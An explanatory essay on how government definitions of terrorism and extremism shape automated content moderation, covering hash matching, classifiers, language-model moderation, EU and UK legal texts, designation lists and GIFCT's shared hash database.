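# Whose Definition of Extremism Is Built into Automated Content Moderation

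## How a government's idea of extremism reaches an automated filter

Content moderation is the work of setting written rules for what people may post on an online platform and enforcing them. According to *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025), enforcement ranges from warning labels and reduced distribution to removing a post or suspending an account. On the largest platforms, software now does much of this work. Companies first used it to find copies of copyrighted videos and of child sexual abuse images. In 2016 several of them announced a shared database for recognising terrorist material, and a year later Google said it would train machine-learning systems to detect such material.

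Extremism is a contested label for views or movements that someone judges to be far outside acceptable politics. Some definitions require violence and others do not, and there is no original to compare against, as there is in a copyright dispute. Terrorist content is a narrower term for material that a law or platform rule ties to terrorist offences or groups, such as incitement, glorification or recruitment. Governments supply many of the definitions in use through laws, lists of banned groups, orders and informal requests, while private companies build and run the filters. Turning a government's definition into a filter takes several steps, and someone makes a choice at each one.

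### Why platforms automate

The most obvious reason to automate moderation is the volume of content. Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells, in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, cite figures from 2023 showing that every minute, Facebook users shared 694,000 stories and YouTube users uploaded more than 500 hours of video. No staff could inspect all that by hand. Scale is still a problem with automation, though. Byman (2022) points out in *Content Moderation Tools to Stop Extremism* that a company that makes hundreds of millions of decisions a day will make a great many mistakes even if its error rate is tiny.

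Speed is another reason to automate. In 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, but in the next 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed another 300,000 that had got through. Human reviewers could not have kept up. Some laws also set deadlines that leave little time for deliberation, such as the European Union's limit of one hour after an official order.

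Critics of automation accept that it can also spare moderators from viewing horrific material for little pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has spent years documenting wrongful removals, considers this the main benefit of these systems. It adds that the people who label material to train the systems face much the same exposure.

### The three tools

The oldest tool is matching, in which software converts a file into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of files that someone has already judged to break the rules. With a cryptographic hash, changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different fingerprint, so anyone can evade the check with a trivial edit. Platforms therefore tend to use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two images look alike. These can still miss altered copies. More than 800 visually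 distinct versions of the Christchurch video were in circulation, which was one reason so many copies got past Facebook's matching. More importantly for this subject, a match doesn't show why someone posted the file, because the same clip has the same hash in a recruitment channel and in a news report.

A classifier is a program that scores how likely previously unseen content is to belong to a category. It learns the category from examples that people have labelled by hand. Macdonald and colleagues describe one that Facebook used on posts that might signal support for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. Facebook automatically removed posts with very high scores and put other high-scoring posts at the front of the queue for human moderators.

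Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the newest of the three. The company can put its written rule straight into the model's instructions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) contrasts this with the older practice of training a model on labelled examples. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how software joins the task instruction, the policy and the content, and the model returns a probability that the content violates the policy. The paper's sample prompt also has slots for the account's name, stated country, follower count and recent posts, so the result can depend on who is posting as well as on the words.

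A company that gives a language model its moderation rules as written instructions can change a rule by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. But *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that this method is too unstable to rely on alone, partly because users can interfere with the model's instructions by planting text in a post.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is moving this way regardless. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company was testing enforcement tools built on large language models. By June, Meta said AI did half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta employees quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) complain that the systems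 miss nuance, particularly outside English. The company replies that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Both could be right, because Meta's figures are averages, which can improve even if the systems handle political posts in smaller languages worse.

Classifiers and language models both produce a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the platform removes a post, hides it or sends it to a person. A false positive is a flagged post that does not meet the definition in use. Precision is the share of flagged posts that meet the definition, and recall is the share of posts meeting the definition that the system flags. If 100 posts break a rule and the filter flags 80 posts, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 75 percent (60 of 80) and its recall is 60 percent (60 of 100). Raising the threshold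 usually reduces false positives but lets more violations through.

### Legal duties and house rules

A post can come down because the law requires it or because the platform's own rules forbid it. In the EU, a national authority can issue a removal order, which is a legally binding instruction to take content down. It can also send a referral, which is a non-binding request that the platform check the content against its own rules. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports just over 3,400 removal orders and almost 190,000 referrals from July 2023 to October 2026. That is more than fifty referrals for every order.

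Both numbers are small compared with what companies find on their own. In 2022, Facebook removed more than 56 million items of terrorist propaganda, and it detected roughly 98 percent of such content before any user reported it.

A platform's own rules can cover much more than the law does. Ecorys, a consultancy that evaluated the Dutch act implementing the EU regulation, found that much of the harmful material online does not meet the law's definition of terrorist content. In the United States, Byman writes, the First Amendment would stop the government from requiring companies to block most hateful speech, so moderation there remains largely voluntary. Other posts break a country's law without breaking any platform rule, and Meta counts its restrictions on these separately. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists over 27 million such restrictions in the second half of 2025. That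 figure covers all subjects, not just terrorism, and includes automatic blocking in Indonesia.

Someone whose post is removed under a government order can argue about what the underlying statute means. If the post is removed under a company's house rules, the company wrote the text and can rewrite it next month. The boundary between the two is less clear in practice, because technology companies often shape their terrorism rules around governments' own lists, as Rogers (2025) observes in *The need for greater transparency in the moderation*.

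### One post, from definition to appeal

The route from a government's definition to a removed post has five steps.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A law describes what counts as terrorism or extremism | Legislators, then the officials and judges who interpret the text |
| List or policy | Officials name particular groups; companies write rules that use those names | Governments and the platform's policy staff |
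| Labels or hashes | People mark examples as violations or add files to a database | Reviewers and annotators, often contractors |
| Threshold | The company picks the scores that trigger removal or review | Engineers and executives |
| Enforcement and appeal | Software or a moderator acts; the user may object | Moderators and appeal reviewers |

An invented case shows how much room for judgment there is at each step. A government puts a rebel group on its designation list, the official list of groups and people it considers terrorist or extremist. Several of the group's imprisoned members go on hunger strike over prison conditions. A woman with no connection to the group posts a photograph of one of the strikers and writes, "Forty days without food. Braver than the ministers who jailed him."

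The EU's regulation on terrorist content covers material that incites, solicits, threatens or gives instruction for a terrorist offence, or that solicits people to take part in a terrorist group's activities. Refusing food is not on the EU's list of terrorist acts, and the post recruits nobody. The regulation also exempts several kinds of publication, including controversial views expressed in public debate. The post is probably lawful under this text. The case is harder if the photograph came from the group itself, because the regulation treats material produced by or circulated for a listed group as an important factor. Officials do not always interpret these provisions the same way, and *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), suggests regular workshops to align the interpretations of national authorities. Other countries define terrorism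 and extremism differently.

But the platform will probably check the post against its own rules rather than the law, and those rules use a list of groups in place of a definition. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy places groups that the United States government designates as terrorist organisations in Tier 1, its strictest category. An American official's decision can therefore determine what a user in Nairobi or Lyon may write. A working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, conceded that government designation has deficiencies but preferred it as a basis because it keeps the effort focused and rests on democratic processes and the rule of law (GIFCT, 2021).

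Meta's policy staff then decide what people may say about a listed group. Until August 2023, the company banned all "praise" of anyone on its internal list, and the woman's post would have been a clear violation. The Intercept (2023) reported that Meta replaced this with a ban on "glorification" and allowed more social and political discussion, after admitting internally that the old rule had censored more speech than intended. No law had changed, but the post has a fair chance of staying up under the new wording.

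A group's tier also affects which posts Meta removes. In Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update*, Tier 2 includes armed groups that fight soldiers without intentionally targeting civilians. Meta removes glorification of groups in either tier, but for Tier 1 it also removes "unclear references". If the woman had posted only the photograph and the words "forty days", the choice of tier might have determined whether Meta removed her post.

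Suppose next that the photograph is a still from one of the group's videos, and that a reviewer added it to a hash database two years ago. The software finds a match and blocks the upload, whatever the caption. It would also block a newspaper from uploading the same picture. If there is no match, the post goes to a classifier trained on examples that people labelled, perhaps under the old "praise" rule. In that case, the classifier will keep giving admiring posts a high score after the company has dropped the rule, until somebody relabels the examples and retrains it. A language model with the new policy in its prompt avoids that delay, but what counts as "glorification" then depends on how the model interprets the word.

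If the post scores 0.85, a moderator will read it at a company that automatically removes posts at 0.95 and sends anything else above 0.70 for review. But if a manager has lowered the removal threshold to 0.80 after an attack, the filter will remove the post before anyone at the company has seen it. Executives do change these thresholds. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content", which made them more likely to leave posts up.

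After the post is removed, the woman can appeal, and a reviewer who knows the language and the conflict might well restore it. The company also decides whether she gets such a reviewer. Meta (2026) has promised that people will keep a key role in the most critical decisions. Its examples are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, and they don't include appeals over a single post. EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals.

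Whether the removal would count as an error depends on the definition used. The post is probably a false positive under the EU's legal definition, but it is a correct hit under Meta's rule before August 2023 and would have raised the filter's precision.

When a filter removes a post admiring a hunger striker, it is unclear whose judgement the removal reflects, because everyone involved can truthfully attribute the decision to someone else. The legislators never outlawed such admiration, and the officials who listed the group did not write the platform's rule. The policy staff took the group's name from a government, and the engineer who set the threshold never saw the post.

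## What extremism and terrorism mean, and where definitions disagree

Whether the woman who admired a hunger striker broke a rule depends on which definition a reviewer applies. GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* compares 82 official definitions: 60 countries' definitions of terrorism, 18 countries' definitions of violent extremism and four from intergovernmental bodies. GIFCT does not rely on any single one, partly because none has universal support.

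### Four notions that people run together

Terrorism usually means a kind of act, while extremism means a kind of view or movement. Suppose four people all want to abolish private property. The first bombs a bank to frighten the government into giving in, which is terrorism. The second has hurt nobody but tells his followers that bombing banks is right, and most people would call him a violent extremist. The third rejects violence but wants to abolish elections and strip property owners of their legal rights. Some governments call this non-violent extremism. The fourth stands for parliament on a promise to abolish private property, a radical position that is lawful in a democracy.

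*Defining Terrorism* (Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić, 2026) quotes the terrorism researcher Tore Bjørgo, who calls terrorism "primarily an extremism of means, not one of ends". A group may plant bombs for a goal that most people share, such as the right to vote, while another may try to bring about a dictatorship only by handing out leaflets. A platform that puts terrorism and extremism in one category has to treat these two groups alike or leave it to whoever applies the rule to distinguish them.

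### What scholars agree on

The best-known attempts at a shared definition come from the scholar Alex Schmid. For his first version, in 1984, he sent a questionnaire to 200 experts and counted the elements that recurred in 109 replies. Violence or force appeared in 83.5 percent, political motives in 65 percent, and fear or terror in 51 percent. He revised this "academic consensus definition" in 1988 and 2011. The 2011 version, which has ten elements, treats terrorism as both a doctrine and a practice, covers states as well as non-state groups, and describes sustained campaigns of coercive violence and fear instead of isolated attacks.

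Lucić and colleagues repeated the count on 470 definitions and found much the same ranking, with violence in 78 percent, politics in 70 percent and fear in just over half. From this they define terrorism as the organised use of force and violence, or the threat of violence, that intentionally spreads fear in order to achieve political objectives through people's anticipated reactions and wider psychological effects. They conclude that the lack of an agreed definition is due more to the word's political and moral charge than to conceptual confusion.

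That is mostly convincing, but the definitions agree less than they appear to. Only a quarter of the 470 definitions mention civilians or non-combatants as victims, and about 15 percent mention the state as a perpetrator. Lucić and colleagues leave both out of their wording, reasoning that terrorists also kill soldiers and police officers and that states can commit terrorism. In real conflicts, people disagree about these same two points, whether an attack on soldiers counts as terrorism and whether a government can be guilty of it.

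Officials also stress different things from scholars. Intimidation appears in almost half of the 66 definitions from governments and other organisations, against 14 percent of the academic and professional ones. Coercion appears about twice as often in the official definitions as in the scholarly ones. Eleven percent of scholars' definitions mention the innocence of the victims, but almost no official ones do. Lucić and colleagues attribute these differences to a state-centred view in which terrorism is mainly a challenge to authority. They also describe an experiment by Freilich, Chermak and Simone, who asked state agencies to judge eight definitions without knowing who had written them. More than 80 percent of respondents favoured the FBI's, and 11 percent favoured Schmid's.

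### Four official texts

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1566 (2004)* contains the closest thing to a global definition of terrorism. It covers criminal acts, including those against civilians, committed with intent to kill or seriously injure, or by taking hostages. Their purpose must be to provoke terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting. They must also be offences under existing treaties on terrorism. The Council added that no political, religious or similar consideration can ever justify them. But the definition is non-binding, according to *The Revised Academic Consensus Definition of Terrorism*, and a UN committee has been trying to agree on a legal one since 1972.

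In the EU, Directive 2017/541 lists intentional crimes, such as attacks on life and physical integrity, that can be terrorist offences. They qualify if the act could seriously damage a country or an international organisation and the offender aims to seriously intimidate a population, unduly compel a government, or destabilise or destroy a country's basic structures. Article 2(7) of Regulation 2021/784 bases its definition of terrorist content on that list. A reviewer who applies this definition usually has to judge both whether the act is a terrorist offence and whether the post incites it or is tied to it in another way the regulation names.

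The legal definition can become broader when people explain it to platforms. Tech Against Terrorism's *What is terrorist content?*, a guide from an initiative that a UN body and several governments have funded, also includes content that "fosters intentions in favour of the terrorist cause". That phrase is not in Article 2(7). A small platform that follows the guide could remove a post that only expresses sympathy.

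Section 1 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 is broader than the UN text. It covers serious violence, but also serious property damage, serious risks to public health or safety, and serious disruption of an electronic system. The person must intend to influence a government or intergovernmental organisation, or to intimidate the public, and must be advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. If the action involves firearms or explosives, prosecutors need not prove the intention to influence or intimidate.

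The UK Government published its *New definition of extremism (2024)* in March 2024 to help departments avoid funding extremists or giving them a platform. It creates no criminal offence. It defines extremism as promoting or advancing an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" that has one of three aims: to negate or destroy other people's fundamental rights; to undermine, overturn or replace the UK's liberal parliamentary democracy and democratic rights; or to intentionally create a permissive environment for others to do either.

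| Definition | Is violence necessary? | What must the person intend? | Is a political aim necessary? | Is a threat to state values necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucić and colleagues | Yes, or the threat of it | To spread fear | Yes | No |
| Resolution 1566 | Yes, or hostage-taking | To kill, injure or take hostages, and to terrorise, intimidate or compel | No | No |
| Directive 2017/541, which Regulation 2021/784 applies to content | No; extensive destruction can be enough | To intimidate, compel or destabilise | No separate requirement | No, but the act must be able to damage a country or international organisation seriously |
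| Terrorism Act 2000, section 1 | No; serious property damage is enough | To influence a government or intimidate the public | Yes, or a religious, racial or ideological one | No |
| UK extremism definition, 2024 | No | To destroy rights, replace democracy or help others do so | An ideology is necessary | Yes, or a threat to other people's rights |

The British government called its 2024 definition narrower than the one it replaced. Withers' *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024) records that the earlier wording covered "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values", including democracy and mutual respect between faiths. An academic article, *New UK Definition of Extremism*, argues that some of the new terms appear to widen the category. The new definition is narrower in requiring an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance, whereas arguing aloud against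 democracy was enough under the old one. But its third aim extends to people who host extremists uncritically or keep associating with them without challenging their views, which supports the article's view. Humanists UK welcomed parts of the definition in *Extremists 'negate the fundamental rights and freedoms of others'* (2024) and criticised others as broad, vague and potentially arbitrary.

### The same cases under each text

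Four hard cases show how much the official texts differ. The verdicts below are based on the wording of those texts, and a court could well disagree with the less certain ones.

| Case | Resolution 1566 | EU directive | Terrorism Act 2000 | UK extremism definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed struggle against apartheid | Yes, if the treaties cover the attacks | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| Sabotage of military equipment without intent to injure | No | Depends on the scale and the danger | Yes, if the damage is serious | Probably not |
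| Peaceful separatism | No | No | No | No |
| Non-violent movement that rejects democracy | No | No | No | Yes, if its ideology is hateful or intolerant |

The apartheid case counts as terrorism under three of the texts but probably not as extremism under the fourth. The terrorism definitions depend on the means used, while the British extremism definition depends on the aim. An armed campaign uses violence to put pressure on a government, but people fighting for equal rights are not trying to destroy anyone's rights, and the British clause about democracy protects only the UK's own democracy.

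Some states have long wanted the definition of terrorism to depend on the cause behind the violence. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Muslim nations had demanded an exemption for "freedom fighters", which had produced a stalemate at the UN. The argument for an exemption is that a definition without one condemns people who have no vote and no peaceful way to get one. The argument against is that every armed group believes in its cause, so an exemption would let each government excuse its friends.

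British law has no exemption either. Mohammed Gul, a British citizen, posted videos of insurgents attacking coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, with commentary that praised the attackers. Some of the footage showed attacks on civilians. Gul said he did not agree with attacking civilians, but considered attacks on the troops a justified defence against invasion. A jury convicted him in 2011, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction in *R v Gul*. Writing for the court, Lords Neuberger and Judge (2013) called the statute's definition "very far reaching indeed". They accepted that it might well cover acts by victims of oppression abroad that many people in Britain would understand or even support.

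The government argued in that case that prosecutorial discretion keeps so wide a definition tolerable. Most of these prosecutions need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, and a case about foreign affairs also needs the Attorney General's permission. At Gul's trial, for example, the prosecution did not seek a conviction over a video about Gaza if all he had encouraged was resistance to attacks on civilians, schools, hospitals and ambulances. The jury acquitted him on that count. The prosecutors made this exception themselves, since the statute contains none. A company that copies the statute's wording into its rules adopts the same wide definition without prosecutors to limit its use, so it has to decide for itself when not to apply it.

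The texts divide differently on sabotage. If someone breaks into an air base at night and wrecks an empty plane's engine without intending death or injury, the act falls outside Resolution 1566. The EU directive covers extensive destruction of public facilities or infrastructure only if it is likely to endanger life or cause major economic loss. Under the British Act, serious damage is enough if the saboteur wants to influence the government for a political cause. The dispute over Britain's ban on the protest group Palestine Action is largely about this part of the Act. The 2024 extremism guidance says it does not target protest groups that sometimes cause disruption without threatening rights or democracy.

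Peaceful separatism is easy to classify under these four texts. The British guidance explicitly excludes parties that want to change the constitution by democratic means. Other governments do not always make violence a condition of extremism, and Russia's extremism law is one example.

A non-violent movement against democracy is harder to classify than the table suggests. The UK Government's guidance says that lawful campaigning is not extremism, but it also objects to Islamist and neo-Nazi groups that are "operating lawfully but are seeking to replace our democracy". The guidance therefore seems inconsistent about whether lawful conduct protects a group from being called extremist. Officials are supposed to resolve this by looking first at intention and then at a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances within six months. That is a sensible safeguard when a civil servant has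 a file on an organisation, but software that scores one post at a time has no record of earlier behaviour to check.

### Why "glorification" is the hardest element

Someone who writes "burn down the barracks on Friday" is calling for a specific act. When someone only praises last year's arsonists as heroes, a reviewer has to guess whether the praise will move anyone to copy them. The EU regulation covers content that advocates terrorist offences indirectly, "such as by the glorification of terrorist acts", but only if it creates a danger that someone will commit such an offence. The corresponding crime in the directive also requires terrorist intent, as FRA explains. Under British law, glorification counts as indirect encouragement only if the audience could reasonably infer that they should do the same.

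A criminal court can hear evidence about intent and danger, but an official preparing a removal order works much faster and without most of a trial's safeguards. For this reason, several experts FRA interviewed thought that definitions from criminal law were unsuited to removal orders. Earlier FRA research found that even in criminal trials, it is often difficult to distinguish radical opinion from glorification.

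FRA published its findings in January 2026, after interviewing 62 officials, company staff, academics and campaigners. People in every professional group named incitement, and glorification in particular, as the main difficulty in interpreting the definition. FRA asked the European Commission to consider reviewing the reference to glorification. The agency does not claim that its interviews are representative, but the complaint carries some weight because it comes from officials, who might be expected to welcome a broad power, as well as from campaigners. A minority of officials said they valued the flexibility. Others said their national law had no concept of glorification and they would not know how to apply it. Some found the term straightforward only when a post concerned a recognised terrorist group, a specific past attack or its perpetrators.

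One official told FRA, "We do not act against political opinions," and others said the vagueness made them more selective, so they ordered removals only in clear cases that would survive a court's scrutiny. This defence is believable when people draft orders one by one, but it is less reassuring when a company puts the same word in its own rules and has software apply it to every upload.

Some critics would replace glorification as a criterion for removal with a rule against material that reviewers can recognise whatever its context, such as footage of beheadings. A machine could apply that rule fairly consistently. But the rule would also remove footage posted by reporters or war-crimes investigators, and it would leave up a well-produced tribute to a bomber that showed no blood.

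The European Court of Human Rights takes a middle position. It accepts restrictions on praise for terrorism in principle, but only where the speaker manifestly incites, glorifies or justifies violence or hatred and goes beyond expressing sympathy. In *Erkizia Almandoz v Spain* (2021), it sided with a Basque politician whom Spanish courts had convicted over a speech at a tribute to a dead member of the armed group ETA. The judges held that politically sensitive statements that do not advocate violence can be part of a protected public debate. The Court considers the content and context of a statement, its potential impact, and the personality and role of the speaker, according to FRA, whereas an automated filter reliably has access only to the content.

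The regulation's exemptions also depend on context. Material does not count as terrorist content if someone shares it for education, journalism, art, research or counter-terrorism, or to express polemical or controversial views in a public debate. The file alone does not show why someone shared it. One official described a video that would clearly have been terrorist content if a university had not shared it for teaching. Others warned that terrorist groups run outlets that pose as news organisations, so a claim to be a journalist does not prove that the exemption applies.

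In practice, officials often go by reputation. "Educational platforms, we don't touch them, if we know them," one told FRA. This probably works well for a university or a national newspaper, but less well for a freelance reporter who writes in Arabic and is unknown to officials, even though the exemption covers her equally. Most interviewees had little experience of such cases so far, so there is little evidence on how often officials get them wrong.

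### "Borderline" and "implicit" extremist content

Platforms and governments also worry about material that breaks no rule, which they often call "borderline" or "lawful but awful" content. Macdonald and Vaughan (2023), in *Moderating Borderline Content While Respecting Fundamental Values*, compare it to driving at 49 kilometres per hour where the limit is 50. The driver has done nothing wrong, and being close to the limit is not a lesser offence. A platform that wants to hide posts its rules permit therefore needs another reason, and companies have had trouble giving one. YouTube described borderline videos as ones that do not "quite cross the line" but that it doesn't necessarily want to recommend, a description that doesn't explain why.

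Definitions of borderline content differ on whether the line is a platform's rules or the law. Macdonald and Vaughan define it as content that falls just short of violating a platform's own rules. *Blurred Boundaries*, a study for the Dutch government by van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues (2025), defines it as material that does not clearly meet the legal definition of terrorist or illegal content. Platform rules often go further than the law, so a post can be borderline under the Dutch study's definition while clearly violating a platform's rules.

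There is a case for some vagueness, because propagandists can learn from precise rules exactly how far they can go, and a fixed text can go out of date as they change tactics. Macdonald and Vaughan acknowledge this but reply that people have kept working towards clearer definitions of terrorism despite the same worries. That is not very encouraging, given the UN's record since 1972. Their practical proposal is better. Companies would stop looking for one short definition of borderline content and instead list each type they consider borderline and define it separately, with independent oversight of additions to the list.

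Van Ginkel and colleagues object to the term "borderline content" because it has no legal definition, and a restriction on speech is legitimate only if it has a basis in law. "Extremist content" has no legal definition either. They advise policymakers to stop using "borderline" and propose "implicit extremist content" instead, meaning material with a concealed meaning that spreads exclusionary and hateful narratives, could cause serious harm, and falls outside the protection of human rights law.

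Propagandists use irony, coded emojis and in-jokes to stay within the rules. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study by the Dutch-based research centre ICCT, gives the example of an AI-generated song against asylum centres. The song alluded to the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigration, indirectly enough to stay in Spotify's charts. The centre proposes five groups of indicators for recognising such material: concealed meaning, harmful affiliations, problematic references to history or current events, implicit calls to action, and presumed intent to cause harm.

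The new term probably does not escape the objection to the old one. It still contains the word "extremist", and the researchers took the indicators from academic literature and policy reports because no statute provided them. The requirement that the content fall outside human rights protection adds a legal test, but someone has to apply it, and the indicators are a loose guide. One of them covers false historical claims meant to deny a state's territorial legitimacy. A peaceful separatist who argued that her region's annexation rested on a forged treaty would fall outside all four official definitions, but under this indicator her treatment would depend on a moderator's view of the treaty. ICCT does stress that moderators must read the indicators together and in context.

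Van Ginkel and colleagues tested a selection of indicators on posts from nine accounts on Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. They included safeguard questions to exempt satire, art and legitimate debate, and marked an indicator as highly subjective when coders disagreed about a post. They found that coders' cultural and political backgrounds could skew the results, at the risk of classing ordinary grievances as extremist. They concluded that a universal and reliable framework was not feasible.

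## Lists of banned groups as a substitute for a definition

Van Ginkel and colleagues found that coders often disagree when they try to recognise extremism from a description. Most large platforms avoid part of this problem by starting from a list of names.

People can define a category by stating a test for membership or by listing its members. "Prime numbers below ten" is a test, and "2, 3, 5 and 7" lists everything that passes it. Logicians call the test an intensional definition and the list an extensional one. Anyone can check the list of primes against the test, but governments have never agreed on a test for terrorist groups. In practice, a group counts as terrorist once somebody with the authority to list it does so.

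Software can apply a list of names more easily than a definition. It can search for a group's name, aliases and logo, or for copies of its videos, but it can't reliably work out whether a militia intends to terrorise civilians. Names are also useful in law, because a bank that must freeze a terrorist's assets needs to know whose account to freeze. GIFCT adds that government lists give technology companies legal backing when they act against a group.

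But a list of groups does not settle what people may say about them. GNET's *Neither Terrorist nor Criminal* (2026), an article from GIFCT's academic research network, points out that a designation identifies which organisations a company should watch, but does not describe their content. The company still has to write a second rule about speech. In the hunger striker's case, anyone could look up whether the group was on the list, but it was harder to decide whether admiring one of its prisoners counted as praising the group.

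### How governments make their lists

Platforms rely mainly on UN and US lists, and those operating in Britain also have to consider the British list.

| List | Who adds a name | Test | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda | A committee of Security Council members | Association with either group | The committee, usually after an independent review |
| US Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTO) | The Secretary of State | A foreign group engages in terrorism that threatens Americans or US national security | The Secretary of State or Congress; a federal appeals court can also set a listing aside |
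| US Specially Designated Global Terrorists (SDGT) | The Secretary of State or the Treasury Secretary | A person or group has committed, or poses a significant risk of committing, terrorism that threatens US security | The department that made the listing |
| UK proscribed organisations | The Home Secretary, with Parliament's approval | The Home Secretary believes the group is "concerned in terrorism" | The Home Secretary; a refusal can go to a special appeal commission |

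These tests differ in how much they depend on a definition. JD Supra's *Understanding the Impact of Different Terrorism Designations* explains that the FTO law takes its definitions of terrorism from two other American statutes. The British test relies on section 1 of the Terrorism Act, so the Home Secretary could apply it to Palestine Action over property damage.

The UN publishes its reasons for listing people. In March 2026, the committee added to its sanctions list an Iraqi man whom it described as a senior leader who had managed finances for Islamic State. The UN Security Council's *UNSCR 1267 Press Release March 26 2026* (2026) gives his alias, nationality and mother's name, and links to a summary of the grounds for listing him.

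Someone on this list can petition an Ombudsperson, who gathers information from governments, interviews the petitioner and makes a recommendation to the committee. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) records that the committee had decided 102 cases by September 2024 and granted 71. These results show that a challenge can succeed, but not that 70 percent of the names on the list are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and some may have changed their behaviour since the committee listed them. The Ombudsperson thought that many listed people did not know his office existed, and he had trouble getting information from governments. In the two cases completed in the previous six months, seven states had not replied to him.

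His office also covers only one of the UN's lists. The UN put the Taliban's names on a separate list in 2011, and petitioners on other lists have to use a different procedure, the focal point, according to the UN Security Council (2024).

Governments can change who counts as a terrorist without rewriting any definition. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to set up a process for designating drug cartels as terrorist organisations. Jones Day's *Mitigating Risk From the Designation of Cartels* (2025) notes that the order neither defined "cartel" nor named one. A month later the State Department listed six Mexican cartels, the street gang MS-13 and the Venezuelan prison gang Tren de Aragua. Until then, GNET explains, the main distinction between terrorist and criminal organisations had been whether they pursued political objectives or profit.

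### How the shared hash database outgrew the UN list

When the big platforms first discussed a joint database of terrorist images in 2016, some executives were reluctant. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020) quotes one who feared that once governments heard about it, "they would all come knocking". But European legislators were threatening regulation after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, and the companies announced the database by the end of the year.

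Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017 and chose the UN's sanctions list as common ground for deciding what to put in their shared database. Under the original rule, they could add an image or video only if a member had removed it as terrorist content and a terrorist organisation or person on the UN list had produced it (GIFCT, 2021). The companies therefore did not have to agree on a definition of terrorism.

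Members share hashes of the files but no data about users. For images, the main method is PDQ, an open-source perceptual hash from Facebook. It shrinks the picture, turns it grey and converts the pattern of light and dark into a 256-bit string. Software then compares two images by counting the bits that differ.

The gunman in the Christchurch attack of March 2019 belonged to no group on the UN list, so under the rule members had no basis for sharing hashes of his video. GIFCT made an exception and then turned it into a procedure, the Content Incident Protocol. Members could share hashes of an attacker's footage if it showed murder or attempted murder in a real attack and was spreading on their platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it was bound to reach them.

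The exception was narrow. In July 2021 the database held hashes of about 320,000 distinct photos and videos. Roughly 93 percent of the hashed content carried labels for UN-listed groups, and the rest came from three attacks, in Christchurch, Halle in Germany, and Glendale, Arizona. Members still could not share the Christchurch gunman's manifesto through the database, because he was not on the UN list and the manifesto circulated as a PDF, a format the database did not accept. The man who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, later in 2019 cited the manifesto as an inspiration.

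GIFCT commissioned proposals from outside experts and then widened the rules. Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), material from UN-listed groups and from attackers covered by an incident protocol still qualifies. Members can now also add attackers' manifestos, a terrorist group's branded publications and links to terrorist content, if they meet four conditions:

- The producer is not a government body.
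- The content carries a logo, slogan, code or other sign of affiliation with a violent extremist group or ideology.
- Hatred of people for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or sex, is central to the producer's ideology.
- The content itself advocates violence by civilians or vigilantes in pursuit of that ideology.

These conditions describe behaviour, but they don't cover everyone most people would call a terrorist. Shining Path, the Maoist insurgents in Peru, would probably fail the third condition because they identified their enemies mainly by class and politics. The first condition excludes an army that films its own atrocities.

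The new system also still uses lists. GIFCT worked with experts to identify manifestos and neo-Nazi publications that meet the conditions. The links come from alerts by Tech Against Terrorism, which cover Islamic State, al-Qaeda and far-right groups that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand has designated. For links, therefore, a group usually has to be on a government's list before anyone applies the behavioural test.

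### What is in the database now, and what a match requires

By the end of 2025 the database contained about 2.4 million hashes, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. They represent roughly 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDFs. About 13 percent of the hashes are labeled with a particular attack. The largest group, almost 120,000 hashes, relates to a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, and about 91,000 relate to the Christchurch attack.

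About 92 percent of hashes have a label for a type of behaviour. Of these labels, about 76 percent are for glorifying terrorist acts, 16 percent for graphic violence, 6 percent for recruitment and instruction, and 2 percent for imminent threats. Officials told FRA that they found glorification, the largest category, the hardest to interpret. Most items in this category may still be easy cases, such as a group's own video celebrating a bombing, but outsiders cannot check this. GIFCT's figures also do not show how many items qualified through the UN list.

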